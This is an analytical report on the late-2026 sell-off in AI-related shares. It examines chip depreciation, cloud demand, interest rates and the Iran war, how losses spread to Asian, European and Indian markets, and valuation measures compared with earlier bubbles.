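The danger for investors is that a company assumes its chips will be useful for five years when they last only three. In the example above, the chips would then earn $90 billion in total, $10 billion less than they cost. But the company would report a profit of $10 billion a year for three years before writing off the remaining $40 billion all at once.

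Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that about three quarters of the quarter's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and their memory and storage. At that pace, Microsoft buys about $136 billion of them a year. Depreciation on one year's purchases would be $27 billion a year over five years, or $45 billion a year over three. The $18 billion difference, about a tenth of Microsoft's operating income at its current rate, would hurt the company but not endanger it. A neocloud with the same problem might still owe money on chips that no longer brought in revenue.

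### The evidence of demand

The October results also gave strong evidence of demand for what the companies were building. Google Cloud, Azure and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), all grew faster than in the previous quarter, and AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that it was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up".

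Jassy expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise its annualized revenue from the current $184 billion to about $360 billion. He also thought AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. That would require growth of 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year, less than half its current growth rate, to get there in ten.

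So far the growth has been profitable. AWS's operating income rose 55% to $17.8 billion, and its margin rose from about 35% to 39%. If new AI capacity were losing money, the margin should have fallen. These figures already account for depreciation, although the heaviest charges are still to come.

Microsoft reported a commercial backlog (contracted future revenue) of $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. The AWS backlog was $578 billion, more than double its level a year earlier and equal to about three years of revenue at the current rate. These contracts make a sudden collapse in cloud sales unlikely, provided the customers can pay.

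Some of those customers are themselves spending investors' money on AI. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements includes OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle. Meta and Oracle are also hyperscalers, so when they rent from AWS, Amazon's AI revenue comes from its competitors' AI spending. A backlog of such contracts is weaker evidence of future revenue than a backlog of the same size from hospitals and banks, because one loss of confidence in AI could affect many of the customers at once. Microsoft signed 12% less new business than a year earlier, according to Gelonghui (格隆汇), although a very large Azure order had inflated the earlier figure.

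Cloud growth shows that AI companies are buying computing power, but they could be doing that entirely with money from their backers. Anthropic's revenue is valuable evidence because it shows that businesses and individuals are paying for the models themselves. Customers are also paying for models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from many developers, where Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier.

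An AI company can grow its revenue quickly and still lose money on every sale if customers don't pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Investors had already seen Anthropic's filing when they cut nearly $500 billion from the market value of Alphabet, which owns part of Anthropic and had just doubled its cloud revenue. They had little reason to doubt that people wanted AI, but they were less sure that Alphabet would gain from selling it.

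## Interest rates, inflation and the Iran war

Much of the profit that investors expected from AI was years away, and what a distant profit is worth today depends on interest rates, which had risen a lot in 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) was 4.03% on February 23, shortly before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026). By October 6, the day of the stock market record, it was about 5.28%. Banks and bond buyers base the price of other long-term loans on this yield, and investors compare it with the return they hope for from shares.

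### From oil to inflation

The war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Gulf exports of crude oil and refined products averaged 17.1 million barrels a day in October, roughly three quarters of the pre-war level, according to AsiaOne's *Oil slumps after midterm election rebuke to Trump* (2026). The shortfall of almost 6 million barrels a day is more than 5% of world consumption. AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that Brent crude, the international benchmark, has traded between about $72 and $114 a barrel since the attack. It was near the top of that range in the week before the election.

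Expensive oil raises gasoline prices immediately and other prices more slowly, as trucking companies, airlines and factories pass on their costs. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), from the September meeting, put inflation at 3.8% in the year to August, against a target of 2%. Core inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, was 3.4%.

The Fed's staff attributed most of the increase in inflation over the past year to earlier tariffs, higher energy and other costs caused by the Iran war, and the AI build-out, which had made technology goods more expensive for consumers. The memory-chip shortage that hurt Intel was probably part of the build-out's effect on prices. AI companies were therefore contributing to the inflation that made their own borrowing more expensive.

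### The Fed's decisions

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, fights inflation by raising the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Borrowing then costs more, people and companies spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. But the Fed can't increase the supply of oil or memory chips by raising rates. *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (Rugaber, 2026) lists energy and AI construction among the causes of inflation that higher rates won't easily curb.

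Central banks often ignore an oil shock for this reason, as long as workers and companies don't start building higher inflation into wages. There was little sign of that in 2026. Average hourly earnings rose 3.1% in the year to August, more slowly than prices. On the other hand, the economy was growing solidly, unemployment was only 4.1%, and core inflation was far above the target. The Fed chose to act:

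- **September 16:** The committee that sets rates voted 12–0 for an increase, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). It was the first in three years, and it defied President Trump's demands for cuts.
- **October 28:** The committee voted 10–2 to keep the rate between 3.75% and 4% while it waited for more information. Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) shows that the two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another quarter-point increase immediately.

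Investors already expected that increase to come in December.

### Why the ten-year yield rose so far

One Fed rate increase doesn't explain a rise of 1.25 percentage points in the ten-year yield. That yield reflects the average overnight rate investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money that long. Both can change without a Fed decision.

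Yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September meeting. According to the minutes, part of the rise reflected strong economic data and expectations of higher Fed rates. Market commentators also pointed to the war, uncertainty about the government's program to buy back its bonds, and heavy borrowing by AI companies, which were competing with the government for the same savings.

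The minutes also separate expected inflation from real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation). Expected inflation accounted for most of the rise in shorter-term yields, and real rates for most of the rise in longer-term ones. The chain from oil to inflation to the Fed therefore explains the two-year yield better than it does the ten-year yield.

The timing also suggests that the war wasn't the only cause. The ten-year yield was 4.282% at the U.S. Treasury's April 8 auction, according to its *Treasury Auction Results* (2026), and 4.468% at its May 12 auction. About two thirds of the rise between February and October came after the May auction, when the war had already lasted more than two months. Investors may have been slow to accept that the war would go on, but AI borrowing and the strong economy also had more time to affect yields.

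### Why fast-growing companies lose most

The steady-growth formula for share prices also shows what a change in interest rates does:

price = cash flow ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Here *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the discount rate, or the return investors require. That return is roughly the Treasury yield plus something extra for risk. If the yield rises by half a point and the extra stays the same, *r* also rises by half a point. For each dollar of next year's cash flow, the price changes as follows:

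| Growth rate | Price when *r* is 8% | Price when *r* is 8.5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33.33 | $28.57 | −14% |
| 2% | $16.67 | $15.38 | −8% |

The faster-growing company loses more because it will receive more of its cash further in the future. When *r* is 8%, about 75% of its value comes from cash it will receive more than ten years from now, compared with 56% for the slower-growing one. Discounting compounds, so raising *r* by half a percentage point reduces the value of a dollar due next year by about 0.5%, but that of a dollar due in 20 years by about 9%.

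The formula is too simple for a company like Nvidia, because no company can outgrow the economy forever. A more realistic model would have a few years of fast growth followed by slow growth, and the effect of rates would depend on how long the fast growth lasted. The formula also assumes that *g* stays the same when *r* rises. If rates rise only because investors expect more inflation, companies can charge more, so *g* also rises and the stock price may hardly change. Higher real rates do lower stock prices, and the rise in long-term yields before September was mostly a rise in real rates.

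AI shares rose for most of 2026 despite higher interest rates. According to the minutes, the rise in US share prices up to September came entirely from actual and expected earnings, while the price investors paid per dollar of earnings fell. This is consistent with higher rates holding share prices back while profits grew fast enough to outweigh the effect.

### What happened on November 4, 5 and 6

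Government bond yields should have risen if interest rates caused the sell-off, and fallen if investors were buying bonds for safety. The figures below come from *蓝色浪潮点燃美股，道指狂飙超1500点，苹果亚马逊微软大涨超5%，原油暴跌金银闪耀* (樊, 2026), *纳指暴泻超1400点，进入回调区间，特斯拉跌超10%。AI产业链遭遇集中抛售* (楚楚, 2026) and *美国重磅公布，美股股指期货、美债，集体异动* (证券时报, 2026). The yields for November 6 are from shortly after that morning's jobs report, and the others are from the end of the day.

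| | November 4 | November 5 | November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude | −8.7%, to $94.62 | +3.9%, to $98.29 | |
| Ten-year yield | −0.06 points, to 4.89% | −0.06 points, to 4.84% | +0.035 points, to 4.87% |
| Two-year yield | 4.58% | −0.12 points, to 4.46% | +0.05 points, to 4.52% |
| Bets on more Fed increases | | weaker | stronger |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | +1.1% |

Oil prices fell sharply on Wednesday, November 4, because traders thought the Democrats' victory would push Trump to end the war. A Democratic Congress could restrict military spending in the Middle East. The drop deepened after Vice President JD Vance wrote that "everyone knows" the war was why Republicans had lost (Geman, 2026, *Oil prices plunge after Vance post on Iran war*). But Carl Larry of the energy data company Enverus was more worried about escalation than hopeful about peace, and Trump said the war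 would end when he wanted it to.

Cheaper oil lowers inflation and gives the Fed less reason to raise rates, which would explain why yields fell too. A survey the same day showed slower growth in the service industries, which may also have lowered yields. Lower yields should have benefited fast-growing companies most, yet shares of chipmakers and neoclouds fell while the wider market rallied.

On Thursday, oil regained about two fifths of Wednesday's loss. This is the best argument that the war played some part in the sell-off, since a rebound in oil could have revived fears about inflation. Oil had moved the whole market before. In September, the S&P 500 fell for four days while oil prices rose sharply, then gained 0.9% on the day Brent dropped almost 3%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026). But renewed inflation fears on November 5 should have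 pushed yields up, and they fell. Exxon Mobil's shares also lost more than 2%, even though oil had become more expensive.

Other news that day should also have raised yields. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 189,000, a sign of a strong labor market, and Dow Jones (2026) reported that the Bank of England had raised its rate for the first time since the war began. US yields nevertheless ended the day at their lowest since early September. 金融界's *非农数据公布前，美债交易员押注收益率将进一步下行* (2026) attributes this to investors seeking safety from the fall in shares. The timing supports this explanation, since chip shares were already falling on Thursday morning while yields were still steady.

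The two-year yield, which depends mostly on what traders expect the Fed to do over the next two years, fell twice as far as the ten-year yield, so traders had apparently concluded that a slump in AI would leave the Fed with less inflation to fight.

Interest rates explain the size of the move even less well than its direction. In the example above, a fall of 0.06 points in *r* raises the price of the faster-growing company by about 2%. *r* would have to rise by about 0.4 points in a day to lower that price by 12%, as much as chip shares fell. That is more than Treasury yields rose in all the weeks before the September meeting. The extra return that investors want for risk may well have jumped on November 5, but that would be a change in their opinion of AI shares, not in interest rates.

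Friday was the only one of the three days with bad news about rates. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, while economists had expected 59,000. Bond yields rose, and traders increased their bets on a Federal Reserve rate increase in December, according to 金融界's *美国10月非农大超预期 市场加大美联储12月加息押注* (2026). Even so, Nasdaq 100 futures were up 1.6% before the market opened, while Dow futures were down 0.9%. Higher rates should have hurt the Nasdaq more than the Dow, so the jobs report does not explain Friday's rebound in technology shares very well. The rebound looks more like a recovery from Thursday's selling.

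### Background condition or trigger

A trigger explains why shares fell on a particular day, while a background condition makes a fall more likely, or worse once it starts. Interest rates were not the trigger on November 5. They are also a poor explanation for the whole slide, because the ten-year yield fell by about 0.44 points between October 6 and November 5, while the Nasdaq Composite lost 11.9%. Other things being equal, that drop in yields would have raised the price of the faster-growing company in the example by 17%.

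They are more convincing as a background condition. However, growth shares are more fragile in the formula when rates are low, contrary to the common argument that high rates make them fragile. Suppose investors lower their growth forecast for a company from 5% to 4.5%. Its price falls by 14% if *r* is 8%, but by 20% if *r* is 7%. Low rates make prices depend more on the distant future, so the same cut in expected growth lowers them further.

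High interest rates hurt AI companies mainly by making their debt more expensive, especially at neoclouds. Even there, the Fed's effect was modest. A CoreWeave bond yielded around 16%, more than 11 points above the Treasury yield, mainly because lenders had doubts about the company. High Treasury yields also made selling AI shares more attractive than it was when safe bonds paid almost nothing, because an investor who sold in November could earn nearly 5% a year from government debt with little risk.

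### The outlook for December

The relief in the bond market didn't last. Before the October jobs report, one options trader had bet that the ten-year yield would fall to 4.7% by the end of the following week, and another that it would fall to about 4.35% by November 20. Instead, the yield was back at 5.1% by November 12, when a post by Trump dampened hopes of a deal with Iran and Brent crude rose 3.3%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reports that market pricing then implied about a 91% chance of a quarter-point rate increase in December.

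The minutes of the Fed's October meeting showed that almost all officials thought another rate increase would probably be appropriate in December. The minutes were published shortly before November 20, when AI shares plunged again. The ten-year yield fell by as much as 0.14 percentage points that day as investors rushed into government bonds, but Xinhua reported that investors still considered a December increase nearly certain. They evidently didn't expect the Fed to rescue AI shares while inflation was so high.

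The jobs report on December 4 was surprisingly weak. Employers had cut 6,000 more jobs in November than they added. Unemployment fell to 4%, but James Knightley of ING Bank attributed this more to people leaving the workforce than to people finding jobs. Consumers also lowered their forecast of inflation over the next year to 3.5%, from 3.7% a month earlier, and Brent crude was down to $91.63 a barrel.

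None of this greatly changed expectations for the December 8 and 9 meeting. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put the chance of a quarter-point increase at roughly 95%. Some officials had recently talked about a larger increase, but traders now thought that even less likely, according to AP. They also expected two more increases in 2027 instead of three.

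Markets had priced in a 95% chance of a 0.25-point increase, equivalent to about 0.24 points, so an increase would exceed expectations by only about 0.01 points and should have little effect on share prices. A decision to wait would leave rates about 0.24 points lower than markets expected. The Fed's signals about 2027 will probably matter more to AI companies, because they plan to borrow heavily that year. The two-year yield suggests that investors had become more pessimistic about rates since the sell-off. It was 4.8% on December 4, about a third of a point higher than on November 5, even though oil had become cheaper.

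## How the sell-off spread to Asia, Europe and India

Tokyo was among the first stock markets to trade on the election results, and investors there sold AI shares straight away. Japan's Nikkei 225 share index opened almost unchanged on Wednesday, November 4, but was down 3.6% by the lunch break, when it was 9:30 p.m. on election night in New York, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Shares Tumble Wednesday Despite Strong Corporate Earnings*. The index recovered in the afternoon and closed down 1.4%. The timing of the early fall is some of the best evidence for the political explanation, which predicted that losses would begin as the results came in. Tokyo had been closed for a holiday on Tuesday, but it had no large US losses to catch up with, because the Nasdaq Composite had moved only 0.3% over the two US sessions since Tokyo last traded.

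### From Wednesday to Friday

Most shares rose in New York on Wednesday, but chip shares fell, and Asian investors responded to that fall. On Thursday South Korea's Kospi lost 5.3%, Taiwan's Taiex lost 3.2% and Japan's Nikkei lost 1.8%. All three markets had closed by 1:30 a.m. in New York, eight hours before Wall Street's worst day began. Advantest and Lasertec, which make equipment for testing and inspecting chips, and the memory maker Kioxia fell much further than the Nikkei, by 13% to 15%, according to 金融界's *全球AI股抛售潮蔓延，日本日经225指数暴跌超6%，较历史高点回撤逾20%* (2026).

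European investors were still pleased with the election, and Germany's DAX set a record on Thursday morning. trend.at's *Europas Börsen steigen* (2026) attributes the good mood to the same hopes of an end to the Iran war that had helped US shares on Wednesday. European shares lost these gains later in the day, but the main indexes closed only about half a percent down. The Nasdaq Composite was already down more than 5% when European trading ended at 11:30 a.m. New York time. European investors had seen most of the fall in US technology shares and still sold fairly little.

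On Thursday morning, Consorsbank analyst Jochen Stanzl said markets were rising because the election result was clear and divided power made political surprises less likely, according to trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 steigt um 0,56 Prozent* (2026). A day later, he said investors feared the Democrats would stop the AI build-out. The election result had not changed, so explanations like these are weaker evidence than the order in which prices moved.

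On Friday, Asian markets reacted to Wall Street's plunge, and the Kospi and the Nikkei each lost about 6%. European markets fell less. The Asian figures below come mainly from Park (2026), in *Black Friday*, 김 (2026), in *떨어지는 반도체주엔 날개가 없다*, and EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Lose 1,374 Points to Close at 41,574.72* (2026). The European figures come from trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 fällt um 1 %* (2026). Thursday's changes for the DAX and Britain's FTSE 100 are calculated from the index levels trend.at reported on the two days.

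| Market | Index | November 5 | November 6 | Both days | Notable shares on November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Kospi | −5.3% | −6.0% | −11.0% | SK Hynix −10.4%, Samsung −6.4% |
| Taiwan | Taiex | −3.2% | −4.5% | −7.6% | TSMC −4.7% |
| Japan | Nikkei 225 | −1.8% | −6.0% | −7.6% | SoftBank −10.6%, Kioxia −10.0% |
| Mainland China | Shanghai Composite | | −1.1% | | CXMT −5.0% |
| Germany | DAX | −0.4% | −1.9% | −2.4% | Siemens Energy +3.7%, Munich Re −4% or worse |
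| Britain | FTSE 100 | −0.4% | −1.0% | −1.4% | |
| Eurozone | Euro Stoxx 50 | −0.6% | −1.0% | −1.5% | ASML +2.7% |
| India | Nifty 50 | | −0.1% in early trading | | IT shares up more than 1% during the day |
| United States | S&P 500 | −4.4% | +0.3% | −4.1% | Nvidia +2.8% |

Over the two days the Kospi fell more than twice as much as the S&P 500, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix account for about 46% of the Korean market's value.

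### How trading halts work in Seoul

The Korea Exchange can interrupt a fall in two ways. A "sidecar" pauses program trading (computerized orders for whole baskets of shares), usually for five minutes, but investors can still sell individual shares. A circuit breaker stops all trading. Its first stage applies when the Kospi has been at least 8% below the previous close for a minute. Trading then stops for 20 minutes, and the exchange collects orders for another ten before executing them at a single price. Further stages apply at 15% and 20%, and the last one ends trading for the day.

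The Kospi's trading halts on Thursday, which Gioino reported, were only sidecars. EconoTimes' *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%* (2026) reports one sidecar on the Kospi and one on the Kosdaq, an index of smaller, mostly technology companies.

On Friday, the Kospi opened 2.2% lower at 9 a.m. and was down more than 8% about three minutes later, which set off the circuit breaker and halted all trading. Investors started selling again soon after trading resumed, and the exchange imposed a sidecar at 9:34. The index then recovered a little.

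A trading halt gives investors time to think and lets buyers see what is for sale. It can also make a fall steeper, because people who expect a halt hurry to sell before it begins. The speed of Friday morning's drop is consistent with this effect but doesn't prove it.

The halt was the Kospi's eleventh circuit breaker of 2026, according to 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화*, and the previous one was on October 15, during the mid-October slide in US technology shares. On July 29 the index had at one point been down more than 10%.

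TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell 9.8% just after Friday's opening, close to the 10% that Taiwan allows a share to rise or fall in a day. The Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, was down 9% at that point, its largest intraday fall in points on record. TSMC then recovered about half of its loss.

Officials in both countries tried to calm investors. South Korea's finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, promised to act quickly against price swings that didn't match the state of the economy. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, said the government would bring in policies to help the market recover and that he hoped people would not panic.

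### How the losses spread

**The chip supply chain** is the most direct link. When Microsoft orders fewer AI chips, Nvidia needs less manufacturing from TSMC and less memory from SK Hynix. The Japanese company Ibiden makes the base layers on which Nvidia mounts its processors. News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls 429 Points as Nvidia Turmoil Rattles Tokyo Stocks* reports that Nvidia-related sales provided about 30% of Ibiden's revenue in the last financial year. If Nvidia cut its purchases by 10%, Ibiden would lose about 3% of its revenue.

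But there was little reason to expect such cuts soon. Like Nomura, Seo Sang-young of the Korean brokerage Mirae Asset expected the American restrictions to matter mainly from 2028 on, and he said demand for server memory was still strong. Three days before the Taiex's Thursday fall, Taiwan's development minister, Yeh Chun-hsien, had said that hardware makers had orders through 2027 and that he expected worries about AI spending to affect Taiwanese shares only briefly, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s Taiex Falls 0.65% as Minister Sees Brief AI Market Impact* (2026). The Taiex lost 12.2% that week, its worst since 2001.

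Time zones determine when each market can react. TSMC also trades in New York, through certificates that represent its Taiwanese shares. When the certificates fall overnight, investors in Taipei know roughly what the shares are worth before their market opens, so the price drops as soon as trading starts. 이데일리's *대만 자취안지수 9% 급락…TSMC·미디어텍 하한가* (2026) attributes Friday's opening plunge to the fall in the certificates and in US chip shares. Because each market reacts to the one that traded before it, one piece of news can look like several.

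Foreign investors had been selling Taiwanese shares for weeks. From the start of October to November 6, they sold $45 billion more than they bought, according to Bloomberg figures that 김 cites. That exceeds the entire Taiwanese market's turnover on Friday, $37.7 billion. Funds that needed cash could sell TSMC's shares as easily as Nvidia's.

Foreign sales explain less of the fall in Seoul on Friday morning. By 9:48, foreigners had sold a net 250 billion won (about $184 million) of shares on the main market. The Kospi was down more than 6% by then, so its companies had lost roughly 260 trillion won of market value, about a thousand times as much. Prices can fall that far on small net sales when buyers lower what they are willing to pay.

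**Borrowed money** may have deepened the falls at the opening. Suppose a Korean investor buys 100 million won of shares, using 60 million won borrowed from a broker. Brokers typically require the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan, here 84 million won. If the shares fall more than 16%, the investor must add money or the broker sells them, often at the start of a later trading day. SK Hynix probably fell further than that over the two days. Forced sales at the opening would help explain why the Kospi, the Taiex and the Nikkei all fell furthest in the morning and then recovered part of the loss. However, individual investors as a group were buying slightly more than they were selling on the Kospi at 9:48, so purchases by some of them exceeded any forced sales by others. 金融界 blames institutions that were reducing their borrowing, but gives no amounts.

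**Currencies** seem to have played a small part. The US dollar turnover figures in EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Fall 4.51% as Turnover Reaches NT$1.25 Trillion* (2026) and its report from the day before imply that the Taiwan dollar weakened by about 1% from Thursday to Friday. An American fund holding the Taiex would then have lost about 5.5% on Friday instead of 4.5%. Losses like that give foreigners another reason to sell, which weakens the currency further. But a weaker currency helps exporters such as TSMC, whose customers mostly pay in US dollars.

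### India's "anti-AI trade"

India's main share indexes hardly moved on Friday. In the first hour or so, the Sensex was up 0.2% and the Nifty 50 was down 0.1%, according to Business Today's *Nifty, Sensex escape Wall Street, Asia rout* (2026). Shortly before the close, Business Today's *India bucks Asian market sell off as 'anti AI trade' gains traction* (2026) reported that India was still avoiding the losses elsewhere in Asia. It quoted Nithin Kamath, head of the brokerage Zerodha, as saying that "having no AI companies" had made Indian markets less volatile.

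Firoz (2026), in *Indian stocks rise despite Wall Street's AI-led sell-off*, reports that foreign investors were putting new money into Indian shares and domestic investors were buying too. So India was a refuge in that money came in while it was leaving Taiwan, but people who bought Indian shares that morning mostly avoided a loss and gained little.

India's information technology (IT) companies were the exception. The Nifty IT index rose more than 1% during the day, according to Business Today's *Global AI selloff* (2026). Companies such as TCS and Infosys sell the work of large numbers of programmers, mostly to Western businesses, and investors have worried that AI will replace much of this work. A slower AI build-out would give them more time. Their shares rose again early on November 20, when AI shares plunged once more, according to Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, HCL Technologies,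 Tech Mahindra* (2026).

Indian IT shares rose, which suggests that a US recession was not investors' main fear. These companies depend on American customers, so investors who mainly feared a recession there would probably have sold Indian IT shares too.

### Comparing the countries

The losses in each country fit well with the explanation that investors feared limits on American data centers, since such limits would hurt the data centers' suppliers most and markets with few AI companies least. South Korea's market fell 11% in two days, Taiwan's and Japan's almost 8%, and the main European markets between 1% and 2.5%, while India's hardly moved on Friday.

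But doubts about the return on AI spending would produce the same ranking. SK Hynix loses the same sale whether a governor refuses Microsoft a permit or Microsoft decides that another data center isn't worth the money. Comparing countries is more useful for ruling out causes that have little to do with AI, such as interest rates or the war, because these should also have hurt India, which imports most of its oil.

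The timing of Taiwan's losses is some evidence that doubts about spending contributed to the sell-off. On Friday the Taiex fell for the seventh trading day in a row, so its losses began on October 29, the first session after Alphabet and Microsoft reported results and almost a week before the election. It fell much faster after the election, though.

The political explanation does not easily account for the fall in shares of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. They lost 5% while the Shanghai market lost 1.1%, even though CXMT's main customers are Chinese and no American governor can stop them from building data centers. Investors may have expected weaker American demand to lower memory prices everywhere, or they may have been selling anything connected with AI.

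ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Siemens Energy makes power equipment for data centers. Both rose on Friday, although limits on building should have hurt them. This was partly because European markets were still open when US technology shares began to recover. Nvidia rose 2.8% that day, and Lam Research, which also makes chip equipment, rose 8.2% after announcing a large share buyback, according to AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026). Asian markets had closed hours earlier, so their Friday losses look worse compared with Europe's results than they would if all the markets had traded at the same time.

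Until Thursday's close, investors in Tokyo were selling AI shares and keeping or buying others. The Nikkei had lost 3.2% since before the election, while the Topix, a much broader Japanese index, was slightly higher. On Friday the Topix fell 5.9%, almost as much as the Nikkei. Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei posts 3rd-largest point drop on record as AI-linked stocks tumble* (2026) reports that the selling spread to nearly all large companies and that analysts cited a new fear of an economic slowdown.

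The sectors that fell most in Tokyo that day included food, oil products and real estate, according to InfoQuest's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นโตเกียว* (2026). Food has some connection to AI because the food company Ajinomoto also makes an insulating film for advanced chips, but oil refiners and landlords have no such connection. In Europe, insurers had the worst losses on Friday. As in New York on Thursday afternoon, the later selling reached companies that limits on data centers would hardly affect.

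After Friday's plunge, the Nikkei also rose on each of the next three trading days, and by November 11 it was slightly above its level before the plunge. One would expect such a quick rebound after forced selling or a short panic, although US shares were recovering at the same time.

The longer slide in Asian chip shares had little to do with the election. The Nikkei set its record on June 22, more than three months before the US indexes set theirs. Samsung and SK Hynix had a combined value of 4.17 quadrillion won on June 25 and 1.89 quadrillion on the morning of November 6, a fall of 55%. Even if they lost a fifth of their value on November 5 and 6, about four fifths of the fall had happened before American votes could have affected it.

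## Valuations and comparison with earlier booms

By the morning of November 6, Samsung and SK Hynix had lost more than half of their combined value since June. The size of that fall doesn't show that the earlier prices were a bubble. If a bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what expected earnings can justify, anyone who claims to see one should be able to predict what will happen next. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, therefore defines a bubble as a strong price rise that implies a predictable strong decline. A testable claim in early October 2026 might have been that AI shares would fall by at least 40% within two years because profits would disappoint. A fall of the same size caused by a wider war would not confirm that claim.

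A correction is a fall in prices of a certain size, whatever its cause. An industry with too much capacity has idle equipment and falling rents, which can happen even if its shares were never expensive. AI computing had too little capacity in 2026, and customers were waiting for it and paying record rents for chips. Shares can also be overpriced when the technology behind them is sound. Investors who bought Cisco, which makes networking equipment, at its peak in 2000 were right about the internet, and the company's yearly revenue has roughly tripled since then. But its shares didn't regain that peak until December 2025.

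### Whether anyone can spot a bubble in time

Fama doubts that economists can reliably tell when prices are too high. People remember the booms that ended in crashes and forget the others. A high price may also mean only that investors have accepted a lower return. An economist needs a model of the return investors should demand to judge whether a price is too high, and if the price doesn't fit the model, the model may be wrong.

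Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Fama and Lars Peter Hansen, argued in 1981 that share prices swing far more than later dividends can justify. He describes bubbles as a social contagion, in which news of rising prices draws in more buyers. He also found that when prices are high compared with past profits, returns over the next ten years or so tend to be low. Fama accepts that pattern but thinks it may reflect investors' willingness to take lower returns in good times.

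Even if Shiller is right, his method doesn't help much in predicting when prices will fall. Shares already looked expensive in December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated prices. The S&P 500 was then at 744. It doubled by March 2000, and was still at 777 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002.

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested Fama's view in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of a US industry had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years. Average returns afterwards weren't unusually low, though, because some of the other industries kept rising. A steep rise therefore makes a crash much more likely, but selling every industry that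 had doubled would not have reliably made money. Shares in memory-chip makers rose fast enough in 2026 to raise this concern, but Nvidia's, up about 50% in just under two years, did not.

### What the valuation ratios showed

The forward price-earnings ratio (forward P/E) divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. The S&P 500's forward P/E was 19.5 in early September, slightly below its five-year average, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). It had fallen to 17.7 by November 5, the lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026).

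Shiller's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so that one very good or bad year matters less. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026) puts the index's CAPE at 38.91 on November 6, compared with a long-run average of 17.45 and a peak of 44.19 in December 1999.

In the table, the October 2025 ratio for the S&P 500 comes from Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet. The technology ratios for 2025 and 2026 come from 樊's *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？* (2026) and EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). The October 6 ratios are estimates based on the index level, and the March 2000 figures are approximate.

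| | March 2000 | October 2025 | October 6, 2026 | November 5–6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 forward P/E | 25 | 23.1 | 19.4 | 17.7 |
| Technology sector forward P/E | 50 | 32 | | 17.1 |
| CAPE | 43 | about 40 | 41 | 38.9 |
| Expected profit as a share of price | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.65% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 6.2% | 4.1% | 5.28% | 4.86% |

US shares were much cheaper at the October 2026 record than in March 2000 by forward P/E, but almost as expensive by CAPE. The two measures give different results because profits have grown so fast. Dividing CAPE by forward P/E shows that the profits analysts expected in November 2026 were about 2.2 times the ten-year average, compared with about 1.7 times in March 2000. CAPE makes shares look more expensive than they are if those profits last, but the forward ratio makes them look too cheap if the profits are a temporary product of the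 AI build-out.

Shares looked expensive compared with government bonds when the market was at its record high. Expected profits were 5.2% of share prices, slightly less than the Treasury yield. By November 6, that percentage was about 0.8 percentage points above the Treasury yield. This is still a small reward for the extra risk of owning shares, although company profits tend to rise with inflation and a bond's interest doesn't.

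In most bubbles, investors pay more and more for each dollar of expected profit. That describes 2025 better than 2026. From its low on April 8, 2025 to late October that year, the S&P 500 rose 38.3% while expected earnings rose only 7.1%, according to Butters. In 2026, up to November 5, earnings estimates rose 34% and prices 7%. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported, in an analysis dated October 21, that the index was up 13.3% for the year and expected profits were up 31%. The figures come from different data firms, but analysts seem to have stayed confident over the next two weeks while investors became less so.

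The technology sector had a lower forward P/E than the whole index for the first time since 2017. *Wie nach Dotcom-Blase und Finanzkrise* (2026) put the fall in the sector's ratio at about 42% in a year and likened it to the aftermath of the dot-com bubble and the financial crisis. Rising profit forecasts caused much of the fall this time, whereas the main cause after the dot-com bubble was a collapse in share prices. The sector also excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index's compilers assign to other sectors.

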